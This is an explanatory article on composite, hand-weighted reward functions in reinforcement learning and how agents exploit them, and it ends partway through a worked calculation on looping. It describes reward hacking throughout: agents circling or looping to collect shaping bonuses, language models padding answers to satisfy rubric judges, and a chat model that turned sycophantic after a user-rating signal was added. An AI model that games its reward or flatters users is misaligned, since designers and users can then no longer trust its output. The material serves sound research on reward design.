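# Composite reward functions with many hand-weighted terms and how agents exploit them

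## What a composite reward is and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a reward function turns what happens into a number. Training then makes the behaviour that brought high numbers more likely. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Most practical tasks have no score like that. A self-driving car should arrive soon, hit nobody, obey the law and not make its passengers sick. Engineers usually measure several of these things separately, multiply each measurement by a number they have picked, and add up the results.

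*Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a set of simulated robot tasks beyond Earth, calls its rewards composite reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of terms that reward progress and terms that penalize things like jerky motion, hard contact and propellant use. An agent trained on such a sum learns to increase it and has no other information about what the engineers intended.

### A car on a short street

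A simulated car drives along a straight street, 100 metres long, with a parking bay at the far end. Once a second, the software reads the state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here, the state consists of the car's position and speed, its distance from the middle of the lane, and the positions of other cars. The software then picks an action, such as a steering angle and how hard to press the accelerator or brake. The rule it uses to choose an action from the state is called the policy. A policy can involve chance, giving each action a probability. Learning means changing the policy.

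One run down the street is an episode. It ends when the car reaches the bay, when it hits something, or when 60 seconds have passed. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory.

Now suppose the designers give the car 10 points for arriving, subtract 20 for a collision, and add half a point for every second it spends in the middle of its lane. A car that drives at 10 metres per second arrives after ten seconds, with 5 points for lane-keeping and 10 for arriving. Its return, the total reward of the trajectory, is 15 points.

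Designers often count later rewards for less. They pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and compute

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9 per second, a point due in ten seconds counts for about a third of a point now. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, gives two reasons for doing this. Cash now is better than cash later, and without a discount the rewards of an endless task may add up to infinity. Because the traffic and the policy can both involve chance, training aims at the expected return, the average over all the trajectories a policy might produce.

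### The weighted sum

In general form, a composite reward is

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a term, which is one measured quantity, and each w is its weight. Some papers call terms attributes or components. In the street example, f₁ is 1 in the second when the car arrives and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 10. The collision term has a weight of −20 and the lane term 0.5. A bonus is a term that adds to the sum, and a penalty is one that subtracts from it. A shaping reward is a term included as a hint about how to do the task, and it can be either a bonus or a penalty.

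Published rewards look much the same. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected the rewards of a number of driving papers, among them one that came with the driving simulator CARLA:

r = 1·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Every term here is a change since the previous step. Δd is progress along the shortest route in metres, Δv is speed in kilometres per hour, and Δc is collision damage. The last two terms are the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk and the share that overlaps the other lane. The weights set how much a change in one quantity counts relative to a change in another. With a weight of 0.05 on speed and 1 on distance, speeding up by one kilometre per hour adds as much reward as five centimetres of progress.

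Only the ratios between the weights affect how a composite reward ranks trajectories, so doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that the scale of the weights is arbitrary, so a designer setting n weights makes only n − 1 real choices. They keep the linear form for their own method, partly because people can read it and partly because a designer who wants a nonlinear effect can put it inside a term.

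Rewards for language models take the same form. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a model that calls tools, describes a reward that adds a correctness score with weight 1 to a weighted reward for grounding, then subtracts weighted penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. The training software passed the reward function only the text of the solution and the reference answer, so code had to extract the grounding, cost and redundancy signals from the transcript. Each term measures something that may be only indirectly related to what the designer cares about.

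Because the terms are added together, the agent also gets points for each one regardless of how it does on the others. The language model gets points for grounding even if its answer is wrong, and the car gets points for staying in its lane even if it never arrives.

### True reward and shaping reward

The true reward measures the outcomes people want, which in the driving example are arriving and not crashing. The half-points for staying in the middle of the lane are a shaping reward, because passengers don't value lane position for its own sake. The agent receives the sum of the true reward and the shaping reward.

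Knox and colleagues summarize the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." One reward in their collection, for crossing intersections where the car cannot see all the traffic, follows this advice: −0.01 for every time step, −10 for a collision, and +1 for getting across. The penalty per step measures an outcome because passengers care about travel time, though it may look like a nudge to hurry.

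The advice is hard to follow when success is rare. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and that agents can struggle to learn from it. The computer game NetHack is an extreme case. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. This happens so seldom that if nothing else were rewarded, every trajectory would earn zero and training would have no basis for favouring one over another. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going down a level. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this as a choice between two extremes: rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's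 intent, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from.

That explains why designers add hints, but not why they fail to keep them apart from the true reward. Driving makes this hard because it has no official score, unlike NetHack, where the goal is to retrieve the amulet. Somebody has to decide what the true reward in driving is before anyone can say which terms are extra, and in some cases the answer depends on where the car is. One reward function that Knox and colleagues looked at rewards the car for staying in the right-hand lane when that lane is free. Some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are passing, so the term measures obedience to the law there but is a hint elsewhere, even though the formula is the same. Drives are also long, and much of their value comes at the end, so designers are tempted to reward something along the way.

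A conflict between a hint and a true outcome is worse than a conflict between two true outcomes. True outcomes do conflict. For example, rewarding fuel savings discourages hard acceleration, even when it would avoid a crash. But Knox and colleagues argue that, if the weights are right, trading one true outcome for another can leave people better off overall, which is the purpose of the weights. When an agent gives up a true outcome to collect more of a hint, nobody benefits. They give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which is sensible on an ordinary day but also discourages the car from moving away from a driver who is behaving unpredictably. The damage can be hard to see, because the hint may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent could reach.

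Still, an agent may need hints about how to do a task before it can learn anything. *Space Robotics Bench* offers its handcrafted terms for this purpose, as a baseline for others to build on, and notes that they may bias an agent towards solutions the designers had already thought of. Shi and Knox make the same criticism of shaping in general, that it puts people's ideas of how to do a task into a reward that should specify the result.

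### How the sum grows

Most designers develop a composite reward by writing a first version, training a policy, watching what it does, then revising the reward and training again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that this is jokingly called "graduate student descent." Eight of the driving teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had started with a linear sum and changed its weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with the agent's driving.

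Designers often add a term to a reward in response to one particular failure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI systems, retells a case from an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable walls and blocks. The first version of the playground had no edges, and the hiders, who got a head start, learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put a boundary around the playground and, presumably as a backup, added a penalty for how far an agent strayed outside it. The fix was reasonable, but it left the reward with a term whose purpose is obscure to anyone who hasn't heard about this exploit.

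CIRL, a driving system that came after the CARLA reward and was trained in the same simulator, also penalizes overlapping the sidewalk and the opposite lane, along with its own terms for steering and speed. It seems to have taken the overlap penalties from the CARLA reward, although Knox and colleagues don't trace their origin. The CARLA reward subtracts 2 points when the overlap goes from none to all of the car and adds them back when the car returns to its lane, while CIRL subtracts a flat 100 for overlapping.

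Language models now do some of this work. *R^2E* (2026), a system for generating rewards automatically, prompts a model to recombine terms from the two best earlier reward functions and make one to three small changes, such as retuning a weight or adding a safety or smoothness penalty. The model is also prompted to identify redundant or harmful terms, so terms can be removed as well as added. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most such systems also produce weighted sums, and their later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients.

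Human designers probably find it harder to remove reward terms than to add them. One observed failure is enough to justify a new term. To remove an old one, a designer needs some confidence that the failure it was added to prevent won't come back, and the person who remembers that failure may have left.

### What counts as exploitation

In the street example, the car could stop in the middle of its lane and sit there until the 60 seconds run out. It would collect half a point sixty times, for a return of 30, compared with 15 for the car that drove to the bay.

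Exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the specified reward through behaviour that the designers themselves would consider worse. To show it, one needs two trajectories, where the first earns more reward than the second but is plainly worse. It must be plainly worse because people disagree about many trade-offs. Passengers, regulators and pedestrians want different things from a car and could argue for a long time about how to balance speed and comfort, but none of them would pick the car that blocks the lane.

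The discount factor is also part of the specification, because changing it can change which behavior scores higher even when the terms and weights stay the same. At γ = 0.99 per second, the parked car still wins, 22.6 to 13.9. At γ = 0.9, it loses, 5.0 to 7.1, because its advantage comes from points earned late.

If training does produce a parked car at γ = 0.99, the learning has worked, because the agent found the trajectory with the higher return. The fault lies in the reward function. Knox and colleagues therefore object to the phrase "reward hacking", which blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. Bad behaviour can also mean that training fell short. A car that crashes after an hour of practice may just not have learned to drive well yet. To tell the two cases apart, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour,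 then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function very likely has a loophole.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the comparison into a formal definition, using policies in place of single trajectories. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

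J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises the one and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the designers reward only the attic and the bedroom, no such pair exists. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can never gain specified reward by making the house worse. If they reward only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the second is truly worth twice as much.

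Rough weights can do the same damage as missing terms. Suppose the designers give a reward of 1 for each room. This is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3. The attic and bedroom together are then worth less than the kitchen (2.5 against 3) but still earn more reward (2 against 1).

This definition of hackability is very broad, however, which limits its use as a warning. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, any two reward functions that order policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. Almost every imperfect reward is therefore hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a reward is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. For a designer working with a particular composite reward,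 it is more useful to ask whether a capable agent can reach a trajectory that scores higher but is actually worse.

Some exploits have little to do with the reward. Later in the hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The flaw was in the simulator's physics, not in the reward for finding hiders. Dharna and colleagues therefore distinguish flawed rewards from environments with exploitable flaws, though they concede that the boundary is unclear.

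When the reward is at fault, it is usually because one of its terms tracked success only until agents were optimized to increase it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the point Charles Goodhart made in 1975 that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. NetHack's score is a fair sign of how well a human is playing, because a human who scores many points is usually getting deeper into the dungeon. In a 2021 NetHack competition, however, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

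## Choosing the terms when several people contribute them

One person could have written all three terms for the car on the short street, but a commercial driving reward would probably have several authors, such as a safety engineer who adds a term for collisions and a fleet manager who adds one for repairs. Knox and colleagues name eight kinds of outcome that such a reward should cover, from travel time to the effects on people outside the car. They list even more groups with a stake in the result, including regulators, cyclists and residents. Even if each author writes a reasonable term, the sum can misrepresent what they all want.

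### Measuring the outcome

When contributors argue about a proposed term, they can apply the advice to measure outcomes and leave out methods. Shi and Knox turn this advice into a routine. The team lists everything it wants from the car, asks why each item matters, and keeps asking why until the answers no longer lead to anything more basic. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways of saving time, so a single term for trip time can replace them. The routine is useful when several people contribute terms, because two people defending rival methods may discover that they want the same thing.

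Each outcome then needs a measurement, and it is easy to choose a poor one. In one of their examples, Shi and Knox measure collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). A car would score badly for braking hard to avoid a child and might score well if it rolled slowly into one. Shi and Knox warn that agents can game some measures, and they recommend using several at once, chosen so that an agent could game them all only by doing roughly what people wanted in the first place. Their paper contains no experiments, so nobody knows yet how well the routine works in practice.

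Even a term that measures the right outcome can get its value wrong. Passengers want to reach their destination, and the obvious term for this pays for the share of the route that the car covers in each time step:

progress = (distance left before the step − distance left after it) / length of the whole route

Over a completed trip these shares add up to 1. The term leaves speed, lane and route to the agent, as the advice recommends. Knox and colleagues apply it to two cars. One always drives exactly halfway and stops, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and his co-authors would certainly choose the second car for their own commutes. But the first earns 0.5 on every trip and the second earns 1 on half its trips and 0 on the rest, so both have an expected progress of 0.5 and training would not favour either.

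The term gives the same reward for every metre, while most of the value to the passenger comes with the last few. Someone stranded halfway may be worse off than someone who never left home. Rewarding only arrival would distinguish between the two cars, but it would also give no reward for a drop-off one street short of the destination. Knox and colleagues consider estimating the value of each drop-off point to the passenger, but the car is unlikely to have the information this requires. For example, a passenger on the way to a drugstore might need urgent medicine or just want a snack. They leave the question open. The advice about outcomes rules out a bonus for lane-keeping, but it doesn't cover how the value of an outcome changes with its amount.

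They had similar trouble with passenger experience. A driver who brakes late can frighten passengers without hitting anything, and a collision term won't measure this. Surveys would, but they interrupt passengers and rely on self-reports. Repeat bookings might be better evidence. A term for obeying the law is even harder to choose. The penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and perhaps prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. If a designer also counts the harm an offence does to other people, the collision term may already include some of it.

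### Harm counted twice and harm nobody counts

Suppose the safety engineer writes a collision penalty equal to the full cost of the crash, in dollars. The fleet manager, working separately, writes a penalty for the cost of repairing the company's car. Both terms measure outcomes. But a crash that damages the car now triggers both, and the sum can rank two crashes in the wrong order:

| Crash | Damage to the car | Damage to others | True cost | Penalty from both terms |
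|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping a concrete pillar | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Knocking over a parked motorbike | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

A car that had to choose between the two would get a higher reward by hitting the motorbike. Neither author wanted that, and they couldn't have found the problem by each checking only their own term.

Deleting one of the terms doesn't work because, as Knox and colleagues explain, each covers something the other doesn't. The collision penalty also covers injuries and other people's property, while the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving without a crash. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects outside the car, and repairs to the car itself, then dropping the last part because the repair term already covers it. The penalties in the table then become 4,000 and 5,000, which is the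 right order. This fix requires someone who knows both terms well enough to notice the overlap.

Shi and Knox propose an algorithm for removing redundant terms. The team draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each variable a measurement cost. The algorithm then finds the cheapest set of variables such that every outcome is either in the set or has all its causes accounted for. It runs quickly, but it can undo the earlier work. If the graph shows speed and following distance as the only causes of collisions, and they are cheaper to measure, the algorithm may drop the collision term and keep the two causes. The reward then once again specifies how to drive, and the agent gets no penalty for a crash whose cause nobody drew, such as a worn tyre.

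Missing terms are harder to spot than overlapping ones because they aren't written down. If nobody on the team represents passengers, the reward may include a term for progress but none for comfort. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier AI safety paper's point that leaving something out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. The agent then loses no reward by accelerating harshly, and will do so whenever that gains a little progress. Theory shows that, under some conditions, optimising such an incomplete reward for long enough leaves people worse off than when training began.

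In language-model training, a composite reward often takes the form of a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for answering one question. A second model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. They also had a panel of three stronger models mark the answers, to separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

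With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% by the end. A stronger judge reduced this to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, but the gaps in the rubric remained. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges comparing answers without it preferred the model from before training. The answers had become more complete but less correct, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in the data carried a positive weight, and the gains came mostly from criteria that an answer meets by including something. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence for this explanation as correlational, but it fits what one would expect, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion and the extra claims don't lower the score unless some criterion penalizes them.

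Asking more people to write criteria should close some gaps. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, had a language model write rubrics in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. One test question asked for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The rubric from a single generic author put the most weight on listing all the companies, while the five-role rubric put the most on admitting that this is impractical and narrowing the scope. Models trained on the combined rubrics beat those trained on the best single-author ones by 1.7 points on a general test of open-ended answers and by 3.4 points on hard health questions. The gains are modest, and five roles played by one model probably share more blind spots than five people would.

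Having more people write criteria also produces more duplicates. Fu and colleagues deleted only criteria with identical wording, leaving in near-duplicates and even criteria that conflict. They argue that agreement between roles may be a sign that something matters, and that merging criteria would require another fallible judgement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats this repetition as a defect. Its method randomly leaves out criteria during training so that the model can't rely on any one of them. If three criteria repeat a requirement and training drops each with probability 0.3, the requirement disappears only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The method therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together.

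The right approach depends on how the repetition arose. If five people independently ask for a safety warning, the extra weight may reflect how much they care about it. The collision and repair penalties are different, because nobody thinks damage to the car should count twice. Either way, a team would do better to set the extra weight deliberately than to let it depend on how many people proposed the same term.

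### Reading a written reward as evidence

Contributors also test their terms in different settings, and a weight that worked in one may be meaningless in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the setting where they wrote it, rather than take it literally.

Their imaginary designer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava because it hasn't occurred to her that the robot might meet any. Her reward still implies some weight for lava, perhaps zero, that she didn't deliberately choose.

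Call the weights Alice wrote w̃, the true weights w*, and her test setting M̃. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in that setting:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average total of each term, such as the number of grass squares crossed, for a robot that optimises w̃ in M̃. Multiplying those totals by the true weights and adding them up gives the true return of the behaviour. The number β stands for Alice's skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a very high β she almost always writes one that works. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around, to give the probability that some set of weights w is the true one:

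P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, or how plausible w was before anyone saw Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. It ensures that w counts as a good fit only if Alice's choice does well compared with the alternatives, so weights that score every behaviour highly gain no advantage. Computing Z(w) exactly would require finding the best behaviour for every possible reward, so the method approximates it.

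The map has no lava, so the lava total is zero whichever reward Alice writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot has good evidence about grass and dirt but none about lava.

Uncertainty about the weights doesn't by itself change the behaviour of a robot that maximises expected reward, because the robot acts as if each weight had its average value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample many plausible sets of weights and plan for the worst of them. Suppose the lava weight could be anything from −10 to 10, and a short cut across one lava square avoids three steps that each lose 1 point. A robot that takes a lava weight of zero literally uses the short cut, but one that plans for the worst case goes around, because crossing the lava could lose 10 points to save 3.

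The tests used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easy version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In the harder one, it received only 50 numbers per square, and nothing in its software recognised lava. One variant imitated reward hacking by using two sensors that had always agreed in training. At test time, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrains. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robots that used the inference did worse because they had to reason from behaviour planned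 on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 raw numbers.

The two-sensor variant matters most for composite rewards, which often contain terms that rise and fall together until an agent finds a place where they don't. The inference then gives the robot a reason to go only where both terms are high.

This caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs the true reward to be a weighted sum of quantities the robot can observe, and it can't supply a comfort term if nothing in the robot's data reflects comfort. It assumes that designers make independent, random errors, but several people on one team may well forget the same thing. It also requires knowing where each author tested their weights, and for a reward that has grown over several years, that information may no longer exist.

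### Writing one reward per setting

Anyone who has tuned a reward for several environments at once knows the problem that Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, set out to solve. A new weight fixes the behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. They let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine the results with the same kind of inference:

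P(w* = w | all the evidence) ∝ P(w) P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) … P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

Each factor after the prior measures how well a candidate w explains the reward that the designer wrote for one environment. A candidate keeps a high probability only if it explains all of these rewards. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

The researchers ran two main user studies with people recruited online. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. The researchers chose a true reward and showed participants only the path it produced. Participants then tried to write a reward that gave the same path. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could measure regret, the true reward lost compared with the best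 possible behaviour, in environments the participants hadn't worked on.

Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for everything, and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also rated its ease of use 84.6% higher. Regret was still lower with separate rewards when Ratner and colleagues applied their inference to the single reward too, so dividing up the work seems to have helped by itself.

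In follow-up experiments with 80 people each, the benefits were smaller across a wider range of tasks, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method did best when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map had all five, each small task was about as hard as the big one. With only two per map, both approaches were easy. The time saved was statistically significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in every case.

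Each participant in the studies wrote all the rewards alone, after seeing the correct behaviour, so no disagreements could arise. The studies therefore didn't test this method with teams, where one group might write the motorway reward and another the parking reward.

### Finding the settings nobody thought of

Both methods rely on environments that somebody has already picked. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), software picks the next one. It keeps a collection of candidate true rewards that fit what the designer has written so far, and searches for an environment in which the designer's next answer should narrow the collection the most. For example, a gap between a car and a traffic cone is useful to show the designer if half the candidates reward squeezing through and the other half reward waiting. An empty road is not useful if all the candidates lead to the same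 driving, because the designer's answer would not rule any of them out.

When the designer adds a term partway through, the software recomputes its beliefs from all the earlier rewards with the new term included. This would suit a reward that several people extend over time, because the software checks each new term against the old environments.

He and Dragan tried the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed rewards for a simplified task in which a car moves to the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. They had ten minutes to get used to the terms and then revised their rewards over four rounds. The study produced 36 reward designs and compared environments chosen by the method with random ones and with ones that looked difficult because they were crowded.

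There was no hidden true reward this time, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as colliding, leaving the track or stopping. Rewards written with the method's environments led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car committed none of these violations, though in several it narrowly missed another vehicle. The designers learned about this problem by watching the drives, and a checklist would not have caught it.

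This was a small study with a very simple simulator, in which the other cars never changed speed. The software has to plan a drive for every candidate reward in every environment it considers, which would take a lot of computation for a realistic problem. It also can't propose a situation that its simulator doesn't contain. If the simulator has no passengers, no environment will show that the reward ignores them, so the person watching would have to think of it themselves.

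### When the designers disagree

All three methods assume that there is one true reward and that every written reward is an imperfect attempt at it. If two authors want different things, multiplying the evidence can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose three candidates for the true reward, A, B and C, are equally plausible at first. The first author's reward gives A a probability of almost 95%, C 5%, and B 0.01%. The second author's reward does the same with A and B swapped. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives C 93%, although each author's reward alone gave it only 5%. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, warn that such calculations are likely to produce garbage when the sources conflict.

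Simply adding the two rewards has a different problem, as one of their examples shows. An assistant is booking a flight for Alice. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6, and one hour for $9. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she has usually bought cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The $9 flight is best under the first reward, and the $1 flight is best under the second. If the rewards are added together, the assistant books the five-hour flight for $2, which neither her request nor her past purchases suggested. She might be happy with it, but the assistant can't know without asking.

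The result also depends on the scale of each reward. If the second reward is multiplied by ten, the $1 flight has the highest total. Scale doesn't matter when one author writes the whole reward, but when two authors' rewards are added together, the author who uses larger numbers has more influence on the result.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore combine behaviour instead of weights. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a batch of trajectories in which 30% come from an agent optimising the first reward and the rest from an agent optimising the second. It then looks for a single reward that would explain the whole batch. Repeating this with other proportions gives a spread of possible rewards. They prove that following any of these does no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee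 is weak, but they show that no method of this kind can give a stronger one.

How the agent should handle the spread depends on the kind of mistake one expects. In the paper's toy kitchen, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough that then becomes either cake or toast, and no step can be undone. One reward gives 3 points for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. If the truth lies somewhere between the behaviours these rewards favour, the robot should make dough and wait. But one reward may be wrong about cake and the other about toast, in which case pasta is best and the robot should leave the flour alone. The paper's main method makes the dough. A variant that allows for separate mistakes in each weight saves the flour, but preparing for more kinds of error means the robot gets less done.

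People often disagree about the reward because their interests conflict, not because someone made a mistake, and then there is no hidden true reward for inference to recover. A passenger in a hurry and a resident who wants quiet streets may both have written down exactly what they want. For this case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of people's correctly stated interests leads to an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. That is a decent argument for adding the interests together, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, and neither will more data about the written rewards. Someone has to choose the weights, and it seems better to do so openly than to use a statistical method and present the resulting compromise as the true reward.

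### When one new signal changes the sum

Companies that train language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT‑4o model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

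OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal seemed useful, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

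Adding a term can change which answer scores higher, even if nobody touches the existing terms. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. If someone adds a user-rating term that gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9, the totals become 1.4 and 1.5, so the flattering answer now scores higher.

OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model also did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users went well too, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to the reward, so the result was weak evidence that the reward was sound. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI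 launched it anyway, finished the rollout on April 25 and began a full rollback three days later.

OpenAI's account is candid, but it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company published neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

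A stranger case from a year later provides better evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT‑5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal written for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Creature words also became more common at nearly the same relative rate when the Nerdy personality was off, although training applied the signal only when it was on. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from Nerdy answers to others, and that reusing the model's own answers as training data may then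 have reinforced it. Whoever wrote the Nerdy reward had good reason to expect it to affect only Nerdy answers.

OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT‑5.5 was already in training by then and developed the same habit, so the company added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

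## Adding guidance without paying for loops

A designer who adds a hint to a reward wants the agent to learn the same behaviour sooner. Sometimes the agent learns to collect the hint instead, and going in circles is often the easiest way to do that. In 1999 three researchers proved that hints of a certain form can never make a loop worthwhile. Many designers still use other forms, some for decent reasons.

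### Three agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. An agent that keeps falling over won't reach a distant goal by accident, so in their first experiments they added a reward for riding towards it. They gave no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

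Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a similar case involving a soccer-playing program by David Andre and Astro Teller. Because possession matters in soccer, the reward included a term for touching the ball. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) explain that such failures occur because the rewards for touches add up, even though each touch is worth much less than a goal.

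The third agent drove a boat in CoastRunners, a racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. OpenAI trained the agent on this score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% higher, on average, than human players.

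### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose a goal lies five steps ahead and is worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. The designers add a hint of 1 point for each step towards the goal, and a step back costs nothing. An agent that walks straight there earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 14.5

An agent that steps forward and back for ever earns a point on every other step:

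1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The designers could shrink the hint, but in this example they would have to cut it to about 0.2 per step to make reaching the goal the best policy from every position. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit would be about 0.02. The more an agent values the distant future, the smaller a safe hint of this kind has to be, and a tiny hint may not guide the agent much.

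It seems better to charge for going back. If a step back costs 1, the loop earns

1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.99³ + … = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.5

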